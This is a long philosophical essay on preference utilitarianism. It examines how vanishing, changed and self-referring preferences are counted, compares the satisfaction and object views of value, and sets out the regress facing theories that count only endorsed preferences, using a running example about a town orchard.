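# Preference utilitarianism and the problem of preferences that vanish, change or refer to themselves

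## What preference utilitarianism claims and where its difficulties begin

Preference utilitarianism is the moral theory that outcomes are good to the extent that they satisfy the preferences of the people they affect. Jeremy Bentham and the other founders of utilitarianism judged outcomes by the pleasure and pain they contain. In the twentieth century, the economist John Harsanyi and the philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Singer judged them by people's preferences instead. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, states the theory as the claim that an action is morally good if and only if it maximises overall preference satisfaction.

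Preference utilitarianism is clear enough when everyone's preferences stay the same. But people lose preferences, acquire new ones and die with old ones unmet. Parents, schools and advertisers change what people want, and some preferences are about preferences. In such cases it is unclear which preferences to count, and sometimes whether there are any to count.

### Preferences, objects and strength

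To have a preference is to favour one state of affairs over another. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, gives the example of an animal in the rain that would rather be warm and dry than wet and cold. The favoured state of affairs is the object of the preference. Suppose a woman named Ana prefers that her town keep its old orchard rather than cut it down. The object of her preference is the orchard's survival.

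Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, defines a preference as satisfied if what the person wants is the case and frustrated if it is not. The definition doesn't mention feelings, so a preference's being satisfied is more like a belief's being true than like a person's being pleased. If Ana wants the orchard to remain and the town fells it while she is abroad, her preference is frustrated even if she never hears of it and stays content. Rønnow-Rasmussen makes the same point in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* with the example of someone who wants the rhinoceros to survive as a species. On this theory, the death of the last animals is bad even if that person never finds out.

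Careful statements of preference utilitarianism count only intrinsic preferences. In *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, Skow (2009) defines an intrinsic desire as one that a person does not have merely because satisfying it is a means to satisfying some other desire. If Ana wanted the orchard only because it would raise the price of her house, and wanted the higher price only to pay for holidays, then counting all three desires would count her desire for holidays three times. We will therefore assume that she wants the orchard for its own sake.

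Many philosophers write "desire" where others write "preference". Strictly, a desire has one object and a preference compares two, but a desire that the orchard survive is easily restated as a preference that it survive rather than not. The word "want" is ambiguous in a more troublesome way. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. Someone who trudges to a dull meeting wants to go in the first sense but perhaps not in the second. Ana is attracted to her orchard, so her example avoids this problem.

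Preferences also differ in strength, and strength alone determines how much each one counts. Suppose Ana's preference has strength 10. Harsanyi based such numbers on the risks people take. In an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he describes a man who pays $5 for a lottery ticket with one chance in 1,000 of winning $1,000. The prize is 200 times the stake in money, but the purchase makes sense only if winning matters to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing $5. Perhaps he badly needs the deposit for a car. Critics, including John Rawls, objected that such choices merely express a person's attitude to gambling. Harsanyi replied that this attitude needs explaining, and that the importance of the prize explains it. His reply fits the man who needs a car better than it fits someone who is simply timid, since the measure would imply that a timid person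 cares little about large prizes.

### The formula

With these terms the basic claim is short. The value of an outcome is the sum of the strengths of the satisfied preferences minus the sum of the strengths of the frustrated ones, over everyone affected:

value = (total strength of satisfied preferences) − (total strength of frustrated preferences)

Suppose that two of Ana's neighbours each prefer, with strength 4, that the town cut down the orchard. Keeping it scores 10 − 4 − 4 = 2, and cutting it down scores 4 + 4 − 10 = −2. The town should therefore keep the orchard, although the majority wants it cut down.

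Skow uses the same subtraction for one person's welfare at one moment. For a whole life, he multiplies the strength of each desire by how long the person has it. The utilitarian formula extends the sum to other people, which assumes that Ana's 10 and a neighbour's 4 lie on one scale. Harsanyi thought that people make such comparisons all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes and upbringing. The method rests on what he called the similarity postulate: once we allow for differences of taste, education and so on, people's psychological reactions are much the same. He conceded that no observation could verify this, and added that the belief that other people have feelings at all rests on the same postulate.

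Why add the strengths up, though, and not look first to whoever is worst off? Harsanyi asked how a rational person would choose between two societies with an equal chance of landing in any position in either. Such a person would maximise expected utility, where "utility" is a number that represents how highly someone ranks an outcome. With *n* positions, each of probability 1/*n*, the expected utility is

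(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

which is the average utility in the society. He also reached a sum by a second route, with weaker assumptions. If each individual's preferences satisfy the axioms of rational choice under risk, if a moral judge's preferences satisfy them too, and if the judge favours any outcome that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, then the judge must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Equal treatment of individuals makes the weights equal.

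The theorem supports adding, but does not by itself show that preferences are the right things to add. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* follows the philosopher John Broome in restating the results in terms of moral and individual value instead of moral and individual preference, so someone could accept the mathematics and hold that value consists in something other than preference. Harsanyi's utilities also score a person's whole situation, whereas the formula above splits that score into separate preferences. This is a simplification, but the loss of one preference is hard to discuss without it.

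Preference utilitarians also disagree about whom "everyone affected" includes and how to count their preferences. Tomasik includes a mouse in pain, though it cannot put into words its wish that the pain stop, and is even willing to give a thermostat an extremely small weight. Harsanyi excluded preferences that spring from sadism, envy or malice. Hare counted them at full strength but expected the victims' suffering to outweigh them in any case likely to arise. When a choice affects how many people will exist, Hare preferred to maximize total utility and Harsanyi average utility.

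### What the theory adds to utilitarianism, and why people adopted it

Sen and Williams, both critics of utilitarianism, divide it into three claims. The first is that the right action is the one with the best consequences. The second is that only welfare makes consequences good. The third is that one assesses a state of affairs by adding up individual welfares. They complain that persons count as individuals in this sum no more than petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption. A preference utilitarian can agree with Bentham on the first and third claims. According to Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, the two differ over what is intrinsically valuable. Vanishing and changing preferences cause difficulties for the preference utilitarian's view of intrinsic value.

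Harsanyi's main reason for the change was a principle he called preference autonomy: the only ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for an individual is that individual's own wants and preferences. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good, have to tell some people that they are wrong about what matters in their own lives. So do followers of G. E. Moore, who ranked outcomes by the intrinsically valuable mental states they contain, such as those of friendship or the appreciation of art. Harsanyi saw no way to prove that people ought to pursue such states if they also pursue other things.

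People pursue things other than their own pleasure. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, argues that people want real love, respect and success, and would not settle for an illusion that felt exactly the same. Parents who make sacrifices for a child aim mainly at the child's happiness, and their own pleasure in helping is secondary. Tomasik adds the example of a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. He also guesses that his own selfish preferences match his selfish hedonic desires about 90 per cent of the time. For most everyday purposes, preference and hedonistic utilitarianism recommend the same thing, so the argument for preference utilitarianism rests on the cases where they differ.

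Economists were also drawn to preferences because they can be measured through choices, which other people can observe, whereas a person knows his happiness by introspection. This advantage is smaller for Harsanyi's theory, which counts the preferences a person would have if he knew the facts. A man with pneumonia may ask for medicine B because he does not know that only A will work. Harsanyi would count the man's informed preference for A, which nobody can observe. He acknowledged this and called informed preferences theoretical constructs. When a person makes a mistake, respecting his judgement therefore means departing from his observable choices.

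Hare reached preference utilitarianism through the logic of moral language. He held that a moral judgement must apply to every situation of the same kind, whichever role one occupies in it. From this he argued that one should take on other people's preferences as if they were one's own and give equal weight to equal interests. He thought any statement about someone's interests would ultimately have to be explained in terms of likings and desires, actual or hypothetical, so it was clearer to speak of desires from the start.

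Singer, who studied under Hare at Oxford and much later moved to hedonism, argued similarly in *Practical Ethics*. He reasoned that if my interests do not count for more than yours merely because they are mine, and interests are what people prefer, then we should promote the satisfaction of everyone's preferences. The theory also let him explain that killing a person who wants to go on living is wrong because it frustrates a wide range of the most central preferences a being can have. A hedonist can count the pleasures the victim loses, but not the frustration of the victim's plans in itself.

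### A person's good and the value of an outcome

A theory of well-being explains what makes a life go well for the person who lives it, while a theory of overall value explains what makes one outcome better than another. Harsanyi (1998), in *A preference-based theory of well-being and a rule-utilitarian theory of morality*, separates the corresponding practical problems of how to have a good life from one's own point of view and how to have one from a moral point of view. Skow and Yu write about well-being, as do many philosophers who have worked on preferences that change or refer to themselves.

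Satisfying a preference may make an outcome better without benefiting the person who holds it. Yu discusses a case from Derek Parfit, in which Parfit meets a stranger who people believe has a fatal disease, and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit's knowing. It is odd to say that Parfit's life has gone better, but much less odd to say that the outcome is better, or even that it is better partly because somebody wanted it. If Ana moves to another continent and still wants the orchard to survive, a preference utilitarian can count her 10 without claiming that the orchard's survival benefits her.

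So an objection to the theory of well-being is not automatically an objection to the theory of overall value. All such objections apply to a utilitarian who defines overall value as the sum of everyone's well-being, but one who adds up satisfied preferences directly avoids those that depend on whether the person benefits, such as Parfit's. Objections about time, change and self-reference are harder to avoid because they concern counting preferences, which both theories require.

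### Four things that can happen to Ana's preference

When every outcome being compared contains the same preferences, the details of the counting hardly matter. Counting only satisfied preferences would rank the outcomes in the same order as the formula, because any strength not counted as satisfied is counted as frustrated. The two methods stop agreeing when preferences come and go. Suppose the town has felled the orchard and Ana then stops minding. If her old preference drops out of the sum, the formula's total rises from −10 to 0, while the count of satisfied preferences stays the same.

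Hare acknowledged that he had not solved how to balance present desires against future ones, or actual desires against those that people would have if someone acted differently. He assigned both questions to the theory of prudence and did not try to answer them in his essay. Ana's case shows why they matter, even without the neighbours.

If the town cuts down the orchard while Ana still cares about it, the score falls from 10 to −10. The score is the same whether the world has lost the orchard, which had value because Ana preferred it, or the match between her preference and the facts.

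Ana may stop caring about the orchard a year before the town cuts it down. The score is then −10 if her former preference still counts and 0 if it does not. The formula does not specify when a person must hold a preference for it to count.

Someone could get her to prefer a car park instead, again with strength 10. Building the car park would then score 10, the same as keeping the orchard would have scored if no one had changed her preference. Yu examines a case with the same structure from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. A pilot called Faith has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests and become one, or swallow a pill that replaces this desire with an equally strong desire to remain a pilot. On this scoring, she should be indifferent between the two options, but hardly anyone thinks so.

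Ana may instead want only that her preferences be satisfied, whatever they are. To score an outcome, a preference utilitarian needs a fact to check, such as whether an orchard is still standing. Ana's preference provides no such fact, because it is only about her preferences and she has no others.

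## Two views of what has value: the satisfied preference or the thing preferred

If the town keeps the orchard, the orchard survives and Ana gets what she wants. A preference utilitarian can place the value in either fact. On the satisfaction view, the value lies in the combination of Ana's wanting the orchard to survive and its surviving. On the object view, the value lies in the orchard's survival, and Ana's preference only explains why it is valuable.

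Rabinowicz and Österberg wrote their joint paper as a dialogue about this choice and left it unresolved. In it, Jan Österberg defends the satisfaction view, as he had in an unpublished draft of 1990. Wlodek Rabinowicz defends the object view, though he claims only that preference utilitarianism is more reasonable in this form if it is reasonable at all. In *Värde grundat på preferens*, a short Swedish version of his side of the argument, Rabinowicz (1996) gives the example of people who want the rainforest to survive for its own sake. They get what they want if and only if it survives. The rainforest's survival and the satisfaction of their preference are still different facts, because the rainforest could have survived without anyone wanting it to.

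### The spectator and the participant

The joint paper connects each view with a picture of how a good utilitarian thinks. Suppose the mayor of Ana's town has to decide about the orchard. She could act as an impartial spectator, who sets aside her own concerns and looks at the matter from outside with equal goodwill towards everyone. She can have goodwill towards Ana without caring about trees. She treats Ana's preference of strength 10 and the neighbours' two preferences of strength 4 as data, and wants only people getting what they want for its own sake.

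Alternatively, she could act as a participant, imagining herself in each person's position and taking on that person's preferences. She acquires Ana's wish that the orchard survive and the neighbours' wish that it go, then decides as she would between conflicting wishes of her own. Ana cares about the orchard, not about her own preference for it, so the participant comes to care about the orchard too.

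Rabinowicz traces the participant to David Hume, who based morality on sympathy, and the spectator, with much simplification, to Immanuel Kant. Kant denied unconditional value to the particular things people happen to will. Someone who accepts this but, unlike Kant, gives unconditional value to people's getting whatever they will comes close to the satisfaction view. John Rawls treated the two pictures as one in *A Theory of Justice*, where an impartial spectator uses sympathetic identification to organise everyone's desires into a single system.

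The mayor should reach the same decision by either method, because the preferences have the same strengths and favour the same options. Brännmark (1998), in *Deltagarmodellen för preferensutilitarism*, sees a practical advantage for the participant, who is already motivated to act on the result. A spectator's wish to do right competes with her other wishes, which she may count twice, once as data and once as temptations. But he also describes a case in which the methods can give different answers. A mother has one banknote and stands before two collecting boxes. Her husband wants to help free political prisoners, and each of her two children wants to save the rainforest. Suppose the father's preference has strength 5 and each child's has strength 3. A spectator adds the children's preferences and gives to the rainforest, by 6 to 5. A participant takes over the father's preference and then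 the first child's, so she already has the second child's preference when she comes to consider it. Considering the same reason twice does not normally make it weigh twice as much, so she may give to the prisoners, by 5 to 3.

Brännmark saw no simple solution, but he suggested that a participant take over each preference together with the experiences and opinions behind it, which would keep the two children's preferences apart. Ana's neighbours pose the same problem, since the mayor could easily take over their two wishes as one. The participant model therefore gives the utilitarian sum only if the participant keeps track of how many people want a thing, as a spectator does from the start. Hare's argument for preference utilitarianism also relied on taking over other people's preferences. In *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, Rabinowicz (2009) returned to an apparent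 gap in this argument and found that a solution he had earlier proposed with a co-author led to several difficulties.

In one of two commentaries on the joint paper published by the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, McNaughton and Garrard (1996) doubted that the models lead to the views. A spectator might sympathize with Ana by sharing her feelings without coming to see the orchard as valuable. They found the link between detachment and satisfaction weaker still. A detached spectator ignores her personal concerns, but detachment doesn't determine what she should value instead. If it stops her from caring about orchards, it is unclear why she should still care that people who want orchards get them. They suggested a simpler origin for the satisfaction view. Utilitarians think welfare is what matters, and some think welfare consists in satisfied preferences. This supports Österberg's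 view better than the spectator does, since the view no longer depends on what a detached person would feel.

### The case for the satisfaction view

Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes one way to argue that welfare consists in getting what one wants. Getting what you want seems at least good for you. The desire theorist proposes that it is the only thing that is good for you, and tests this against apparent counterexamples. Friendship and knowledge seem good for people whatever they want, but almost everyone wants them. If we imagine a strange person with no interest in either, it is at least as plausible that they would do him no good. Satisfied desire may therefore be what all these cases have in common and what explains the value in each. An object theorist can accept much of this and say that friendship is good for those who want it, but he cannot identify one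 kind of good that is present in every case.

A utilitarian needs such a common factor to add up value. If an orchard and a library each have value in their own right, it is hard to see how anyone could subtract the value of one from the value of the other. Partly for this reason, Rønnow-Rasmussen suspects that the object view cannot serve as a utilitarian's theory of value. On the satisfaction view, every gain is a gain in the same thing, measured by the strength of the preferences.

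Another argument for the satisfaction view appeals to intrinsic value. Many philosophers think that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on the thing's own features. Being preferred by Ana is not one of the orchard's own features, because it depends on Ana. But the satisfied preference includes both her attitude and the orchard's survival, so its value need not depend on anything outside it. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, cites Österberg and Alexander Sarch for this argument and thinks it may explain why the satisfaction view keeps its supporters.

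Rabinowicz replies by distinguishing the features for which people value a thing from whatever gives rise to its value. Ana might say that the orchard matters because of its old trees and its blossom, without mentioning her state of mind. A participant who has taken over her preference can give the same reasons. The preference gives rise to the value roughly as a social convention gives rise to the rules of chess. A player can explain why a move is legal by referring to the move and the position on the board, without mentioning the convention. Van Weelden gives a different answer for well-being, which is that whatever is good for a person is good because of some relation to her, so it should not be surprising if it depends on her attitudes.

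### The case for the object view

Suppose a man wants to understand the theory of relativity out of pure curiosity. The matter affects nobody else, and he would keep the wish if he were well informed and thought it over. Rabinowicz thinks that what a moral theory counts as valuable in such a case should coincide with the man's own aims. On the object view it does, because his understanding relativity is valuable. On the satisfaction view, only the satisfaction of his desire is valuable, and he may be indifferent to that, because his desire to understand relativity is not conditional on his having that desire.

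According to Rabinowicz, the satisfaction view also depends on attitudes that its defenders cannot take seriously. He adapts a point from the eighteenth-century moralist Joseph Butler, who argued that self-love depends on our having other desires. If satisfaction is the only thing of value, then orchards, knowledge and everything else that people ordinarily want have none. Yet satisfaction is possible only because people go on wanting such things. A defender can answer that preferring a thing is different from judging it to have intrinsic value, so Ana makes no mistake by wanting an orchard that has none. But it is still hard to see why getting what one wants should be valuable if everything one wants is worthless. Rabinowicz is willing to count satisfaction as one value among others, since many people do attach importance to getting their way as such, but he does not see how it could be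 the only one.

The object view is also closer to the common belief that many different things have value, including some that are not good for anyone. People care about the variety of species, equality and beautiful landscapes in deserted places. If they would keep these preferences after careful thought, then on this view each has a value of its own. Rabinowicz admits that this takes his view some distance from ordinary utilitarianism.

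It also makes the problem of adding harder. Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons, because they treat a conflict between people like a conflict between one person's desires and let the stronger side win. Rabinowicz replies that even one person's conflicts, such as between ambition and friendship, cannot always be settled by comparing strengths, and that other people's preferences can remain just as separate in a participant's mind. This reply preserves the distinction between persons, but if it is right, the mayor cannot always decide about the orchard with the simple sum 10 − 4 − 4.

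### What has value and what explains it

Van Weelden defends the object view as a theory of well-being. He separates three questions: which things are good for a person, why they are good for her, and how well her life is going. He illustrates the difference between the first two with an example from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. Ronnie wants to dance, and there will be dancing at a party. Schroeder says that Ronnie's reason for going is simply that there will be dancing. Ronnie's desire explains why this is a reason for him, but it is not part of the reason. This fits Ronnie's psychology better, since he is attracted by the dancing and not by a fact about his own mind. Van Weelden applies the same reasoning to well-being, saying that dancing is good for Ronnie and that his desire explains why.

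He concedes that the two views may give the same total for any given person. Whenever Ronnie gets to dance, both imply that his well-being rises by the same amount. But a theory can give the right totals for the wrong reasons. Suppose that a thing is good for someone if and only if the actor William Shatner wants it for them, and that Shatner, being benevolent, wants everyone to have exactly what they desire. This absurd theory would give the same totals as a desire theory.

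Van Weelden thinks that the satisfaction view, which he calls the combo view, also gives the wrong explanation. His example is Evangeline, who wants to meet Shatner. On the satisfaction view, the combination of her wanting to meet him and her meeting him is good for her, but the meeting in itself is not. The combination would be good for her even if she were indifferent to it, so nothing becomes good for Evangeline because she cares about it. This makes the satisfaction view an objective theory of well-being, like those on which knowledge is good for people whatever they want, except that it lists only one good. A defender could add that Evangeline must also want the combination, but a regress threatens if each satisfaction needs a further desire to make it good.

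This is a serious objection for anyone who adopted a desire theory because it seemed to make people's good depend on what they care about. A utilitarian may have adopted it for other reasons. Hedonists can hold that pleasure is good for people whether or not they want it, and a preference utilitarian could hold the same about satisfied preferences, though she would then have to explain why nothing else is good for people in this way. Van Weelden allows that a benevolent and impartial angel might well see the combination as the valuable thing. He thinks we should take Evangeline's viewpoint because we are asking what is good for her. A preference utilitarian ranking whole outcomes is asking a question much closer to the angel's, so van Weelden's argument supports the object view less in that case.

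### When nobody wants the orchard

So far, the two views differ on why an outcome is good but give the same ranking of outcomes. With Rabinowicz's version of the object view, the rankings differ too, because he counts only actual preferences.

He introduces it in answer to a common objection. According to this objection, preference utilitarians seem to agree with common sense that unspoilt nature is valuable, but only because people happen to care about it. If everyone were indifferent to the rainforest, its survival would have no value. Rabinowicz thinks this objection succeeds against the satisfaction view, on which we judge each imagined situation by the preferences people have in it. On his own view, we judge each one by the preferences people actually have about it. Someone who cares about the rainforest may want it to survive even if nobody cared about it. Its survival in that case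 would be valuable, although it would satisfy no one.

Suppose Ana wants the orchard to survive whether or not she goes on caring about it, and her neighbours want it gone whether or not they go on caring. If we set aside the worry about adding unlike values, we can score imagined situations where Ana doesn't care and where nobody does.

| Situation | Satisfaction view: keep / cut down | Object view with actual preferences: keep / cut down |
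|---|---|---|
| Preferences as they are | 2 / −2 | 2 / −2 |
| Ana does not care, neighbours unchanged | −8 / 8 | 2 / −2 |
| Nobody cares | 0 / 0 | 2 / −2 |

When only the neighbours care, keeping the orchard frustrates their two preferences and satisfies none, so on the satisfaction view the town should cut it down. On Rabinowicz's view the town should keep it, even though everyone in that situation who has a preference wants it cut down. When nobody cares, the town has no reason to choose either way on the satisfaction view, but on the object view it is still better that the orchard survive. If Ana wanted the orchard kept only for as long as she cared about it, her preference would not count in favour of keeping it in a situation where she doesn't care. With only the neighbours caring, the figures on both views would then be −8 for keeping it and 8 for cutting it down.

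The table compares possible situations, not earlier and later times. A separate question is whether Ana's preference still counts next year if she has lost it by then. Van Weelden points out that a supporter of either view can require the preference and its object to exist at the same time.

It is not obvious why actual preferences should have this authority. A participant who considers an orchard among people who are indifferent to it could presumably adopt their indifference. Rabinowicz is inclined to say she should not, but admits he does not quite know how to argue for this. His main worry is that if the preferences of merely possible people counted in judging their own situation, they would have to count in judging the actual world too. There are too many possible points of view, and they might cancel one another out. She could instead judge each situation only by the preferences of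 the people in it. The rainforest would then have intrinsic value in one possible world and none in another, which he thinks contradicts the idea of intrinsic value.

Rabinowicz uses an analogy, which he credits to Krister Bykvist, to show how value can come from preferences without varying with them. A convention fixes how long a metre is, and his umbrella is one metre long. If people had adopted a longer standard, they would have called the umbrella shorter than a metre, but its length would have been the same, and by our standard it would still be one metre long. Likewise, actual preferences fix which things are valuable, and those things remain valuable in possible worlds where people prefer something else. Rabinowicz thinks this commits him to treating values as something we project onto the world. McNaughton and Garrard disagree, because philosophers who define green by the colour responses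 of actual human beings do not usually conclude that colours are projections.

Sven Danielsson objected that if value stays the same however preferences vary, it does not depend on preferences at all. Rabinowicz modified his position in response, saying that value is always relative to a set of preferences, which we normally leave unstated because we are judging by our own. Let V(s, p) be the value of situation s judged by preferences p. The satisfaction column of the table gives V(s, pₛ), where pₛ is the preferences people have in s. The object column gives V(s, p₀), where p₀ is the preferences people actually have. If p₀ were different, different things would be valuable, so value in the object column also depends on preferences.

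Judging by p₀ can lead to the kind of result that van Roojen (1996), the other commentator in the symposium, objected to. He argued that, depending on what people actually want, the object view can recommend decidedly anti-utilitarian choices for situations in which people want something else. The view seemed to him to suit a different outlook, on which people are the best judges of what is valuable and we ought to defer to them. McNaughton and Garrard also denied that the object view is utilitarian. They imagined a limiting case in which actual people preferred a world with no sentient beings. That world would be valuable on Rabinowicz's view, although it would contain nobody whose life could go well.

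Torbjörn Tännsjö had made a similar complaint, describing the object view as an objective list of valuable things combined with a theory of where their value comes from. Rabinowicz replied that there is no sharp line between a theory of what is valuable and a theory of the nature of value, and that people who discuss preference utilitarianism often have the object view in mind. This may justify calling the object view preference utilitarianism, but it doesn't address the case in which the town keeps the orchard against the wishes of everyone who cares.

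Van Roojen suggested two repairs that both drop the restriction to actual preferences. One treats people's preferences as evidence of what is valuable. Since people make mistakes, we should look at what they would prefer if they had full information and reasoned well. If all actual and possible people would then agree, the restriction is unnecessary, and if they agreed that only human well-being is intrinsically valuable, the resulting theory would be utilitarian. If they would still disagree, we have no grounds for trusting actual people over possible ones, and we should accept that value is relative.

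His other repair starts from welfare. Perhaps the orchard's survival is part of Ana's good because she wants it. Van Roojen notes that John Stuart Mill allowed virtue to be part of the happiness of those who desire it. A benevolent mayor would then want the orchard to survive for Ana's sake, but would want a fountain in a world where Ana wanted one. This version judges each situation by the preferences of the people in it, so both columns of the table are the same. It makes no anti-utilitarian recommendations, but it loses the advantage that Rabinowicz claimed in the rainforest case, because the rainforest's survival would again have no value if everyone were indifferent to it.

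### What would decide between the views

The satisfaction view and an object view repaired in this second way rank every outcome alike, so no example about what the town should do can distinguish them. A preference utilitarian has to choose between them on other grounds, such as whether she thinks the values of things as different as orchards and libraries can be added together.

Rabinowicz's own version is easier to test against particular cases, but the same reader is likely to agree with it in one of the table's two imagined situations and disagree in the other. If nobody minds either way, many people will feel that it is still better to keep the old trees, as his view implies. If the neighbours want the trees gone and nobody in that situation wants them kept, it seems high-handed to keep them because of preferences that no one there has. Someone who trusts both reactions cannot accept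 either column of the table as it stands. She could perhaps say, as Rabinowicz allows, that satisfaction is one value among others, but she would then have to explain how much each value counts.

Rabinowicz defends the restriction to actual preferences by comparing it with our lack of concern about horrors in merely possible worlds. The comparison works for situations that will never occur, but it is less clear how the restriction applies when the town can influence what people want. Suppose the town is considering a campaign that would end Ana's interest in the orchard. If the campaign goes ahead, her indifference will be as real then as her preference is now, so Rabinowicz would need a rule for deciding which attitude counts as the actual one. A supporter of the satisfaction view can score the two outcomes without such a rule, but has to explain what would be wrong with Zinke's second way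 of satisfying preferences, which is to change them until they fit the facts.

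## The view that only endorsed or idealised preferences count, and the regress it faces

On both the satisfaction view and the object view, all of Ana's preferences have counted so far. Many preference utilitarians think that some preferences should not count, either because the person would rather be without them or because they rest on ignorance. They usually decide which ones to leave out by the person's own judgement, or the judgement she would make if she knew more. Overruling her on anyone else's authority would mean abandoning the principle Harsanyi called preference autonomy. But approving of a preference seems to be having another preference, and it is unclear why that one should count.

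### Wanting not to want

The best-known case comes from Harry Frankfurt's paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). A man hates his drug addiction and struggles against it, but his craving always wins. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain. Frankfurt calls these first-order desires, because they are desires to do or not to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves a person to act. The addict has such a volition, because he wants his desire to refrain to win. By forming it he identifies with that desire and withdraws from the craving, so he can say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own.

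A second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same craving but no second-order volitions. He may reason well about how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires is strongest. A third is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt also imagines a physician who wants to crave the drug in order to understand his patients, but has no wish to take it. Giving him the drug might satisfy none of his desires, since his second-order desire is for the craving.

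Suppose the unwilling addict's craving has strength 20, his desire to refrain has strength 6, and his volition that this desire should win has strength 8. If all three count, taking the drug scores 20 − 6 − 8 = 6 and refraining scores −6. If we exclude the craving because he disowns it, taking the drug scores −14 and refraining scores 14. If the craving had strength 10, his other two preferences would outweigh it without a filter. So the case for a filter depends on cravings that are stronger than all the person's opposing preferences combined. A filter need not exclude the pain of withdrawal, because the addict also prefers not to suffer and does not disown that preference.

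Heathwood discusses a purer example from Derek Parfit. Someone injects you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. You will always have a supply, and neither the desire nor the injection will be pleasant or painful. The drug would add thousands of satisfied desires to your life, but it hardly seems to make your life better. Parfit suggested counting only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Heathwood replies with the example of a person who diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five others. He prefers, on the whole, the outcome in which he dies, but that outcome isn't the best one for him. This counts against global preferences as a measure of well-being, but much less against a utilitarian who is ranking whole outcomes.

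Heathwood's own solution is to count desires of every order, provided the person is genuinely attracted to what he wants. This works better for the case of Parfit's addict, who gets nothing from the injections, than for that of Frankfurt's, who may find his drug very attractive.

Appealing to second-order preferences also doesn't help if the addict wants to lose his craving only for the sake of something else. *Explaining Higher-Order Desires* (2008), a blog post, considers an addict who wants to be rid of his craving because it damages his health. If he wants the drug more than he wants health, then by the same reasoning he should want even more strongly to be rid of his concern for health. His second-order desires would have the same relative strengths as his first-order ones. This argument assumes that a craving makes people want the means of satisfying it as reliably as a concern for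 health does, which may be false. Still, for a utilitarian who counts only intrinsic preferences, the addict's wish to lose his craving counts only if he wants to lose it for its own sake.

She must also decide whether to count only the preferences that people endorse or all except those they disown. Frankfurt classes all non-human animals and very young children as wantons, so if she requires endorsement, she has to ignore the preference of Tomasik's mouse for its pain to stop. If she excludes only disowned preferences, she can still count it.

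People can disown the wrong preferences, though. Watson imagines a man who thinks that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and show that his nature is corrupt. If we exclude whatever a person disowns, we have to exclude these inclinations. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, starts with Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that her craving is not part of her true self. Knobe then reverses the case and argues that the order of a desire is not what matters. Frankfurt himself allowed that people can form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought. This did little harm to his theory, which was about freedom of the will, but it matters to someone who uses those volitions to decide whose preferences to satisfy.

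### What an informed person would want

An obvious remedy is to ask what people would want if they knew the facts. Harsanyi's patient who asks for the wrong medicine is mistaken only about how to get well, so a utilitarian who counts only intrinsic preferences can already recommend the right one. Idealisation makes a difference when an intrinsic preference comes from ignorance. Suppose one of Ana's neighbours heard as a boy that the orchard was haunted, and now hates it for its own sake.

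Murphy (1999) quotes Richard Brandt's test, under which a desire is irrational if it could not survive clear and repeated judgements about established facts. If the neighbour's hatred would fade once he kept the truth in mind, his preference of strength 4 no longer counts, and the score for keeping the orchard rises from 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 to 10 − 4 = 6.

Peter Railton's account, which Murphy also quotes, involves two versions of the same person. Someone's good is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The example of a lost tourist shows why Railton needs both versions. If the tourist were fully informed, he would know every street and have no use for a map, but he would want his actual, lost self to want one. Murphy points out that, of the theories he compares, only Railton's relies on second-order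 desires.

The unwilling addict shows how much this difference matters. He may know everything there is to know about heroin and still crave it. Brandt's test would then count the craving, while Railton's informed adviser would presumably not want him to have that craving.

David Lewis (1999) combined idealisation with second-order desire in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989. He held that to value a thing is to desire to desire it, so the addict doesn't value the drug. On his account, a thing is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions, so facts about value are facts about human psychology.

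### The regress

Suppose a utilitarian holds that satisfying a preference is good only because the person endorses it, that is, has a further preference that it be satisfied. If Ana prefers that the orchard survive (P₁), then on this view satisfying P₁ is good because she also prefers that P₁ be satisfied (P₂).

But P₂ is a preference too. If satisfying P₂ is good without endorsement, then endorsement is not what makes satisfying preferences good, and it is unclear why P₁ needed it. If satisfying P₂ is good only because Ana endorses it, she must have P₃, a preference that P₂ be satisfied. The same argument applies to P₃, and so on without end.

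People presumably have only a limited number of such preferences. Let Pₙ be the last in Ana's series. She has no preference that endorses Pₙ, so satisfying it is not good. Satisfying Pₙ₋₁ is then not good either, because its value depended on Pₙ. We can repeat this step until we reach P₁, so the rule leaves no preference in the series that matters. An endless series would not help much. Under the rule, satisfying each preference would be good if and only if satisfying the next one is, and this condition is met whether satisfying all of them is good or satisfying none of them is.

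Van Weelden raises this regress against attempts to explain the value of satisfied preferences by further preferences. He thinks it makes it hard to see where any value comes from. He also points out that such attempts return to the object view one level up, since the satisfied preference is now the object of a second preference and gets its value from that. And he sees no principled reason why only desires for satisfaction can make their objects good. If P₂ can make it good that P₁ is satisfied, P₁ should be able to make it good that the orchard survives.

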